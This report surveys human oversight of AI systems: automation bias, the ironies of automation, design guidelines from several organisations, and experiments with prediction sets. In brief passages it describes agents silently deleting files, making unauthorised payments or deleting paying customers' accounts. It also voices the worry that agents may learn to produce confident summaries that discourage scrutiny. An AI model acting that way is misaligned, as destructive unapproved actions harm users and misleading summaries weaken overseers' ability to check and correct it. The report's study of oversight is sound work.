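# Designing human-AI teams: user choice, explicit assumptions and planning for failure

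## Why is a person in the loop not enough to make an AI system safe?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. A radiologist who reads scans with the help of image-analysis software is part of such a team, and so is an office manager who hands a database chore to an AI assistant. The usual safety arrangement is for the AI system to do much of the work and a person to check it. This person is called a human in the loop, and must review, approve or correct what the AI system does while it is in use. Oversight is a broader term for watching an AI system's work and being able to stop, correct or overrule it.

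Lawmakers and software companies both rely on a person in the loop. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the power to intervene and override outputs, and chatbot companies advise users to double-check answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, and that today's products give users almost none of what they need to check well.

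Moving the person further from the work does not solve this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in at exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. People who approve each decision start rubber-stamping once the volume rises. People who monitor become less vigilant over time, and people who review overall results learn late that the system has harmed a particular person.

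The reviewer's job also depends on whether the system advises or acts. A decision aid produces advice, such as a risk score or a suggested diagnosis, so the reviewer has one output to judge, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with tools such as files, email or a database. Its intermediate steps arrive faster than anyone can read them, and some change things before anyone has looked. The known failures that Mitchell and colleagues list include agents silently editing or deleting files, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data.

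A company might ask an agent to "remove inactive customer accounts". "Inactive" could mean no login for a year or no purchase for a year, and "remove" could mean archive or permanently delete. A customer who pays for a subscription every month and never logs in is inactive under the first definition but not the second. The agent can act on either definition without producing an error message. An employee in the loop may see a request to approve one database command that affects several thousand rows. The command works as written, so to catch the mistake the employee would have to think of the subscribers who never log in, who are not mentioned on the screen.

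### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of why this employee is badly placed is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns chemical plants and cockpits. Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that leads to the direct opposite of what one would expect.

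In her argument, the designer sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for them. The operator's remaining duties are to watch the automatic system and to take over or call for help when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may have lost this skill. If the process then oscillates, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also acquire a working understanding of a process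 only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

The operator also lacks what researchers now call situation awareness, which means knowing what is currently going on in a process well enough to step in. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to do this. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, a Communications of the ACM article that applies lessons from aviation to AI, gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985. The crew of the Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, the pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet towards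 the ocean.

People are bad at monitoring, even though it looks like the easier duty. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 indicating that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for a drifting variable until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

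The harder problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, and now asks the operator to confirm that the computer is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Even with better displays, nobody can check such decisions one by one as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable overall, and if human judgement was too weak for the job, it is unclear how far that assessment can be trusted.

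Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they are out of practice and have more to do. Better automation gives operators fewer chances to practise, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies rather than running her own experiment, and she allowed for exceptions. Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the machine can shut itself down and nobody needs to take over. She added that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Both points matter for the customer accounts, because a database clean-up, unlike an aircraft with a failed engine, can wait until Monday. But the employee, like the plant operator, loses practice. Someone who once tidied the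 customer list by hand would know that schools stop logging in every summer, but after two years of clean-ups run by an agent, perhaps nobody in the office knows this.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the ironies apply fully to AI agents, and that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper takes part of its evidence from developers' own accounts of how dull and tiring the work has become. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission requests. They fear that if developers train agents on approvals that tired people gave, the agents may learn to produce smooth, confident summaries that people scrutinise even less. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the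 user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can appear within a single session, whereas loss of skill takes months or years. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong prompt from the machine, either without checking other information or despite contrary information.

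Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. She had 80 students perform a simplified flight task, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a prompt that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these prompts, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

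The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. A team can therefore improve on average while getting worse in the cases where the machine errs, and whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those errors are. The students also underestimated the machine's accuracy, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%. This suggests that telling people a system makes mistakes does not by itself get them to look for those mistakes.

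Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions that the researchers had simulated the AI, so the figures do not carry over directly to clinics.

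Training in the use of AI has a similar limit. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, as about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice that one group received, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial shows that trained people who are free to ignore AI advice can still be misled by it, but not how much the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

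The effort of correcting an AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The employee with the customer accounts faces the same problem if approving takes one click but disagreeing means writing a new database query.

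Making the system more accurate does not by itself solve the problem. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but people are less ready to catch the ones that remain. This is experimental support for Bainbridge's point about successful automation.

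### Misuse and disuse

People also ignore machines that are right. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied human factors in automation, gave the two opposite failures the names that the field still uses. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, while disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

Lee and See (2004) describe a case of each in *Trust in Automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Disuse can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft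 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept the identification.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often cause them by overlooking how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose that a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. Over a thousand hours the operator hears about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Switching the alarm off soon seems sensible. An employee would likewise learn to ignore an agent's warnings if it attached one to every database command. Measures meant to reduce misuse can therefore cause disuse, so a designer who wants people to distrust the machine more has to work out when they should distrust it.

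Parasuraman and Riley call it abuse when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for how it will affect human performance. The operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine, much like the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described, and this encourages both misuse and disuse.

It is still unclear how far people can learn to avoid both errors. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This allowed the experiment to detect both when people accepted wrong advice and when they refused good advice. The cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched whether the advice deserved trust. This may be because the academy teaches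 its cadets about AI, but the study did not randomly assign people to West Point, and Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove the cause.

### Three practices and how each should reduce harm

Given these difficulties, making the human part of the team effective involves giving users real choices, stating the assumptions of the system and its designers explicitly, and planning for failure.

Giving people real choices should keep them making the decisions. If the agent asks the employee whether to archive the accounts or delete them, the employee has to think about the difference, whereas they can approve a finished command simply because they have no objection. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* similarly recommends that users control when they engage and how closely they oversee the work, with the person as pilot and the AI as co-pilot. However, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential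 Decisions* (2026) stresses that a person may keep formal authority over a decision while the system shifts attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape their judgement. If the agent presents deletion as the standard option and mentions archiving in small print, the employee still formally chooses, but the presentation steers them towards deletion.

Explicit assumptions should let people notice errors early. Before changing the database, the agent could state that it will treat an account as inactive after twelve months without a login, and that it takes "remove" to mean permanent deletion. This makes Bainbridge's impossible task more manageable. The employee cannot inspect several thousand deletions but can read one rule, and may know that many paying customers never log in, which the agent's instructions don't mention.

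Planning for failure should limit the damage when neither the choice nor the stated assumptions prevented the mistake. The company might decide beforehand that the agent may only archive accounts, that they stay recoverable for ninety days, and that a named employee handles complaints. The subscriber who finds her account gone then gets it back the same afternoon. Choices and stated assumptions both depend on the same busy person's attention, so they are likely to fail together, but an archived account can be recovered even if the employee approved everything without reading it.

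Each of these routes is a hypothesis about how people will behave, and similar remedies have backfired before. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea from automation to training, procedures and design, the standard tools for helping operators. They argue that these too can worsen the problem they were meant to reduce. People may miss the option that matters in a long menu, skip a list of assumptions as they skip terms and conditions, or approve actions carelessly because a dependable undo button makes it feel safe.

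## Where does the guidance come from, and how well has it been tested?

Researchers who study how people use computers have published advice on designing AI systems for more than twenty years. Much of it was scattered across papers from separate academic communities, so designers had trouble finding it. Since 2019, companies, academics and a professional society have gathered this advice into short lists. All the lists described here include user choice, explicit assumptions and planning for failure, in varying forms. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some authors started from the earlier lists.

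### How the authors compiled the lists

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) presents 18 guidelines developed at Microsoft. The team gathered 168 candidate recommendations from industry guidelines, public articles and scholarly papers. Three members sorted these into 35 concepts and dropped those that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI. Eleven members then tried out the remaining 20 on 13 products and features, looking for places where a product followed or broke each one. The team merged, split and deleted some of the 20 to reach the final 18.

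The guidelines fall into four phases of use:

- Initially, the system should make clear what it can do and how well it can do it.
- During interaction, it should choose its moments to interrupt, show relevant information, respect social norms and avoid reinforcing biases.
- When it is wrong, people should be able to call it up, dismiss it and correct it easily, and to find out why it did what it did. If it is unsure what the user wants, it should ask or degrade gracefully, which means falling back to a smaller, safer service.
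- Over time, it should learn from the user but change cautiously, announce changes and offer settings for its behaviour as a whole.

Amershi and colleagues wanted guidelines that a reviewer could check by looking at a product's interface, so they dropped the advice to "be especially conservative in the beginning" when their evaluators could not find any product that followed it. They also left out Eric Horvitz's 1999 principle that a system should weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties before acting, because engineers have to build this into the underlying model. For the company whose agent cleans up customer accounts, the most useful safeguard may be a database that keeps deleted records for ninety days, which a reviewer might not see in the interface either.

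The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association with more than 3,000 members, bases its guidance on accidents and experiments with automation. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* contains eleven recommendations that cite about forty years of research. Four apply to AI in general, including one that would make developers liable for how their systems perform, since users often cannot know when a system has reached its limits. The other seven concern safety-critical work such as flying and healthcare. For this work, HFES wants developers to demonstrate that operators can notice a failing system and take over in time to avoid an accident, even when they are inattentive or busy with something else.

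The technology companies' own advice is less formal. Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group published the *People + AI Guidebook* in 2019 and updated it in 2021. Its six chapters follow the development of a product and come with worksheets. The group drew on over a hundred Google employees, industry experts and academic research. Its shorter *PAIR AI Design Principles* covers topics including user autonomy and safety.

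Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) sets out five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with what people want, privacy and security. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can read files freely but by default needs approval before it changes anything. Users can grant standing permission for routine tasks. Anthropic also describes an agent that, when asked to "organize my files", deletes what it takes to be duplicates, much as the agent in the office might delete paying subscribers. The company describes the framework as early and reports no test of it.

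Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, give a much fuller account of their method. They developed 24 guidelines for teams of people and agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They began with a workshop where 15 experts in human-AI teaming watched a video of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. The experts imagined working for a company that wanted a similar agent with better teamwork, and turned general guidelines, including Microsoft's, into requirements for it. They wanted the agent to check with the user when it was uncertain, for instance about whether a food was gluten-free, and not to go ahead with payments or changes to files. One expert warned that nobody wants "an explanation for every click".

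The experts also noticed that the guidelines they were given were mostly about the AI, with little on how the person should adapt to it. They asked for guidelines that cover the other team members and the surrounding organisation, and that allow for changes in the team over time. They preferred separate advice for people and agents to advice for the team as a whole, because the two are such unequal partners.

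Yurrita and colleagues then searched a large database of computing research and kept 93 of the 241 papers they found. All 93 report empirical work in which people communicated with a language model or an agent in natural language. The papers yielded 481 recommendations, including repeats. When a paper made no recommendation, the researchers derived one from its results. For example, a finding that AI characters should have emotional intelligence became advice to build it in. A recommendation can therefore come from an empirical paper even if no one has tested whether following it helps. Studies of agents were scarce in July 2025, six months after Operator's release, so the search had to include work on language models more generally.

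They distilled the workshop and the papers into 27 guidelines, later reduced to 24, which run from setting up a team to finishing its work. Each is addressed to one or more of four parties: the agent, the person who works with it, the team designer (roughly, the team's manager) and the organisation. In the customer accounts example, the agent would tell the employee about its capabilities and limitations, and the employee would use prompts that help to verify its output. The team designer would customise the agent for the task, perhaps by removing its ability to delete. The organisation would provide training and audit the arrangement from time to time. These duties spread the work of catching mistakes beyond the person who clicks "approve", but they depend on one another, because an employee without training will not know which prompts expose a mistake.

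### The three practices in each list

The table gives the wording in each collection that comes closest to each practice.

| Collection | User choice | Explicit assumptions | Planning for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amershi and colleagues | "Provide global controls" | "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do" | "Scope services when in doubt" |
| Google PAIR, guidebook and design principles | "Design for the appropriate level of user autonomy" | "set expectations for system-change" | "Treat safety as an evolving endeavor" |
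| HFES | "support the ability of people to make appropriate 'opt out' decisions" | "Any known limitation … must be made transparent to the users" | "must be designed to revert to a safe state" |
| Anthropic | "humans can stop Claude whenever they want and redirect its approach" | "shows its planned actions through a real-time to-do checklist" | "read-only permissions by default" |
| Yurrita and colleagues | "Break down and scaffold the task collaboratively" | "Inform your teammate about your capabilities and limitations" | "Course-correct LLM agents that stray from team goals" |

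User choice in this guidance covers three different powers, and a person could have any one of them without the others. Microsoft's users can adjust settings, Anthropic's can interrupt the agent, and Yurrita and colleagues want people and agents to divide up the task together.

Most of the entries on assumptions concern what a system can do in general, but the mistake with the customer accounts came from how the agent understood one request. Claude Code's checklist comes closer to showing how an agent has understood a request, but an item that reads "delete inactive accounts" would still not show which definition of inactive the agent had chosen. Anthropic admits it has not settled how much detail to show, because too little leaves people unable to judge the agent's progress and too much overwhelms them.

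HFES makes the most concrete demand about failure, since engineers can specify a safe state and test whether a system reaches it. Anthropic's read-only default limits the damage an agent can do before anyone approves an action, but the company's framework does not cover undoing an action.

### What the experts judged

The largest expert review of the Microsoft guidelines involved 49 people who worked in or studied user interface design. Amershi and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists at a large software company. Each examined one AI feature, such as route planning or email filtering, in a product they knew. They looked for examples of the product following or breaking each guideline, and rated how clear the guideline was. Across 20 products, they gave 785 responses: 313 cases of following a guideline, 277 of breaking one, 89 in between and 106 where the guideline did not apply.

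This shows that designers can recognise the guidelines in ordinary products and that companies often ignore them. Participants found many violations of the guidelines on stating how well a system works, explaining what it did and providing global controls. These guidelines are directly relevant to assumptions and choice. However, a product could be counted as following a guideline when it did very little. One participant credited a music service with admitting that it makes mistakes because it introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like".

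Some guidelines were also hard to judge by inspection. Nobody found an example of the guideline on scoping services when in doubt in either of the two social networks, and one participant said that seeing one would require using a product for a long time. Eleven more experts then compared old and new wordings of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight. These evaluations did not test whether products that broke the guidelines harmed their users.

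Yurrita and colleagues came a little closer to testing whether the guidelines could prevent harm. They gave ten new experts a scenario in which a person and an AI assistant for health, coding, legal work or travel ran into trouble. For each guideline, the experts tried to think of actions that could have prevented the problem. They also rated each group of guidelines for relevance and clarity. Five did this in writing and five aloud. The researchers discarded one written response because its quality dropped noticeably, possibly from fatigue, which left nine sets of ratings.

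They conclude that the guidelines can help prevent such problems at work. But the experts already knew what had gone wrong and could consult a sample action for each guideline. An organisation has to choose precautions before it knows which mistake the agent will make, and then keep to them. One expert doubted that an organisation would keep to them, saying that a database of failures would be useful but that people tend to write very bad documentation.

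The exercise was more informative about where the guidelines apply. Apart from minor doubts, the experts found all of them relevant to the coding and legal assistants, but some groups of guidelines seemed irrelevant to the travel assistant. One expert asked, "Who is the team here?", unsure whether the team was the customer or a customer service department. Someone booking a single holiday has no team designer or management to carry out an audit.

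After consulting experts, Yurrita and colleagues merged three pairs of overlapping guidelines, reducing the total from 27 to 24. They also made the team designer, rather than the user, responsible for customising the agent, because the experts thought this too demanding for lay people, even with training. The experts worried that step-by-step explanations might lead people to rely on an agent too much, so Yurrita and colleagues changed "explanations" to "information" in the guideline on verifying output. It is not obvious that people would rely less on information than on explanations.

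### What users expected

Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) asked ordinary users about the 18 Microsoft guidelines in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. For each guideline, they ran a factorial survey, an experiment in which people read short descriptions that differ in controlled ways and then answer questions. They collected 1,300 responses through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

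Every participant read about two fictional products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. In the survey on making clear what a system can do, both products coached people practising a presentation. Users of one were told that it would comment on their speed, filler words and inappropriate language, while users of the other were told only that it would help them improve their style. The design also varied how well the AI worked, so some participants read that both products worked well most of the time and others read that both worked well only sometimes. Participants then rated how in control they would feel with each product, how much they would trust it and how useful they would find it. They also said which product they preferred.

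Li and colleagues discarded two surveys because participants did not reliably notice the intended difference. One concerned the guideline on making clear how well a system works, so the surveys provide no result on telling people how often the AI makes mistakes. After further checks, 1,043 participants remained. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* that in almost all the surveys, people preferred the product that followed the guideline. However, some participants felt that personalisation might limit them, and those who preferred the product that broke a guideline often cited worries about privacy and trust.

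In most of the surveys, Li and colleagues detected no difference in a guideline's effect between the more reliable and the less reliable AI. They had wondered whether good design might make people less critical of a product that performs poorly. That would have a downside for safety, because extra trust in an unreliable system can lead to misuse.

Anderson and colleagues' closer analysis of 1,016 of the participants shows that feeling in control can be only loosely related to having control. In the survey on explanations, one product had a button that would explain what the AI had done. Participants read about the button but never saw an explanation, yet the median rating for feeling in control rose from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Nearly all of those who still did not feel in control were more cautious than average about technology, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that such people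 may need to see an actual explanation. Their caution seems reasonable given the evidence in the first section.

Survey participants rated their agreement with the statement "I would expect the product to have a harmful or injurious outcome." Their answers record what they expected after reading a few sentences about office software. Li and colleagues deliberately chose products with moderate stakes, and argued that experts rather than consumers should evaluate systems that can cause extreme harm. They also did not try to establish whether the guidelines work, because they thought earlier research on topics such as explanations had covered that. Their method gives designers an inexpensive way to compare ideas before building anything, and they cite studies in which attitudes measured in factorial surveys predicted behaviour.

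To find out whether a guideline prevents harm, researchers would have to let people use a system that makes known mistakes, apply the guideline for only some of those people, and count the mistakes that get through. Skitka's flight task tested an automated aid this way by counting missed events. The expert reviews and surveys did not test the guidelines this way. A list of 18 or 24 guidelines would be hard to test as a whole, because any benefit could come from one guideline while another does harm.

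### Are the guidelines too general to act on?

Designers who accept the advice may still not know how to apply it. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) collected 280 guidelines from industry sources, including Microsoft and Google, and interviewed 21 practitioners at 14 organisations. They found that the guidelines call for designers and engineers to work together, but that concrete knowledge of how to do so is lacking. Companies usually have designers specify what users need and engineers build it. With AI, users' needs also affect the choice of training data and the behaviour of the model, which designers often do not understand well enough to specify. The interviewees' projects rarely began with users' needs, and designers instead shaped products around what the AI could already do.

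HFES similarly says that the principles governments have published are sound but need more detail. In *AI and Design*, a Google Design interview, one speaker described the statements in Google's guidebook as "more suggestive than declarative".

Amershi and colleagues chose guidelines that would apply to many products. They accept that this involves a trade-off, and expect that fields such as robot-assisted surgery and finance may need their own guidelines. Yurrita and colleagues add specific strategies to each guideline, but still describe the result as a starting point for organisations to adapt.

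The customer accounts example shows how much the guidelines still need adapting. "Scope services when in doubt" is good advice for an agent that is unsure what "inactive" means, but it does not specify how unsure the agent must be before it stops, and it does not help if the agent picks a definition without registering any doubt. A rule that agents may archive accounts but never delete them would be easy to follow and check, but it could not have made Microsoft's list because it would be useless for most of the products that the 49 participants examined.

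## Do people decide better when the AI offers several options?

A guideline is easier to test when it concerns a single design decision, such as whether a system gives its user one answer or several. Thousands of people have taken part in experiments on lists of options.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put the possibilities in order in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten levels of automation. Researchers often cite it in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it in 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

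1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
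9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

From level 6 onwards, the computer no longer needs consent. Software that suggests one diagnosis to a radiologist is at level 4, and the agent that asks the office employee to approve a database command is at level 5. A short list, at level 3, leaves the person more to decide than either of these, but less than the full list at level 2. An agent that pauses to offer a choice of approach also leaves the person more to decide than levels 4 and 5 do. Most of the experiments compare short lists with full ones, so they are largely about helping people by removing options.

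### Why a single recommendation invites automation bias

When a system recommends one answer, a person can agree with a click, but to disagree they have to think of another answer, find reasons for it and be ready to defend choosing it over the recommendation of a system that is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, the tendency to favor whatever one hears first. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own.

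A single answer also doesn't show how close the alternatives were. The software would give the answer "eczema" whether the model put its probability at 50% or 99%. It could print the percentage beside the answer, but the doctor would still have to work out what else the rash might be. A list gives her at least one other diagnosis to compare.

### How a prediction set works

The simplest list always contains the model's three best guesses. A prediction set is a short list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and its length varies from case to case. Designers usually build prediction sets with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any model that scores each possible answer.

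The designer sets aside calibration cases whose right answers are known. For each case, the designer calculates a score by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. The score is near 0 when the model gave the right answer a high probability and near 1 when it gave that answer almost no chance. The designer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and α is the error rate.

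Suppose a clinic has 19 photographs of rashes with confirmed diagnoses and accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. For a new patient, the model gives eczema 0.50, psoriasis 0.30, ringworm 0.12 and lupus 0.08, so the doctor sees eczema and psoriasis. If the model had given eczema 0.95, she would have seen only eczema.

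If the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier 19, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places the score is at or below the threshold, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. This holds however accurate the model is, but a less accurate model needs larger sets to reach 90%.

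The 90% guarantee holds only on average. An unlucky choice of 19 photographs could produce a threshold that is too strict, so a real clinic would want many more. The sets could also leave out the right answer far more often for one group, such as patients with darker skin, and less often for everyone else. If the clinic starts to see a different kind of patient, the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time unaided. If the set contains the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, and she picks it out in 90% of those, she would be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all cases, a gain of 11 percentage points. But if she picked it out in less than about 78% of the cases where the set contained it, she would do better without the set. Lowering the error rate means the sets leave out the right answer less often, but it also makes them longer and the choice harder.

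### Experiments that restricted people's choices

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 judgements from 2,751 people recruited online, who sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, boat and bear. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, while the image classifier used to build the lists of options, called prediction sets, was right 84.8% of the time. In a strict version of the system, people had to choose from the prediction set. A lenient version added an "Other" button for picking a category outside it.

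People were more accurate with the strict version at every error rate where the system was competitive. This is surprising, because the lenient version lets people correct cases where the set is wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people using the lenient version corrected fewer of these cases than they got wrong when the set contained the right answer. Some of those mistakes were probably wrong choices within the set, which the strict version also allows, so this count does not fully explain the difference. But the results suggest that people were poor at judging when to overrule the set, as they are with a single recommendation.

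To find the best error rate, a designer has to test many settings on people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the number of trials by assuming that someone who finds the right answer in a list of five would also find it in a list of three that still contains it. A designer can then infer from one judgement how that person would have done under many other settings. The study's 120 calibration photographs give 120 possible thresholds, and about seven well-chosen judgements are enough to get one result for each. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual, because a person can't see the same photograph for the first time twice. On average, though, people were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right answer, except on easy photographs.

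*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of connected decisions. In the study, 1,600 people played a total of 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring tiles. An AI trained on the game rated every burning tile, and the system scaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Players could choose only among tiles rated within a certain margin of the best one. Apart from a small random element, a margin of 0 leaves only the AI's top-rated tile, so the AI is in effect playing alone. With a margin of 1, the player can choose any burning tile, so the AI has no influence.

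At the best margin, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score depended on how many tiles caught fire. Most of the improvement over unaided players came from the AI, which already played much better than they did, but players added a little more by choosing among the tiles it rated highest. The two extreme margins reproduce the AI alone and the person alone, so a designer who finds the best margin should do at least as well as either on average. Straitouri and colleagues describe the game as a toy task and say that high-stakes uses would also have to account for safety and fairness.

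### Experiments that left people free to ignore the list

Most products cannot force users to pick from a list. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) let people answer as they liked. Their main experiment was a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people. Each participant named an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three best guesses, and 50 saw prediction sets.

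Cresswell and colleagues set up the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. The prediction sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated the model's uncertainty. The last column of the table gives the prediction sets' advantage over the fixed lists as the difference in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

| Task | Possible answers | Average length of prediction set | Set contained right answer | Model's first guess was right | Advantage over three guesses |
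|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 94.1% | 83.3% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 91.8% | 67.2% | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.7 |

All three advantages were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with three guesses. Cresswell and colleagues then gave another 50 people slightly longer prediction sets, averaging 2.77 options, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People also did better with prediction sets than with no help on all three tasks, but the fixed lists did not clearly improve results on the object task.

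However, on two of the three tasks, the model's first guess was right more often than the people it was helping. On the emotion task, the model alone scored 67.2%, about eight points more than people with prediction sets. On the object task, people did better than the model with or without its help. A list of options can therefore improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the model alone.

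Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one option and were in effect a single recommendation, which complicates the case for offering several. Unlike an ordinary recommendation, the sets also showed participants when the model was confident, and participants seem to have used this signal sensibly. On the object task, they were told that the sets were right 94% of the time and chose from them 95% of the time, compared with 97% for the fixed lists. But these overall rates do not show whether people chose outside the sets when the sets were wrong.

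None of these experiments compared several options with a single recommendation for every case, which is the comparison most relevant to automation bias. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller made that comparison in 2022. Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar's team hand-picked the photographs, partly to highlight cases where the model's first guess was wrong, and such cases favour a longer list.

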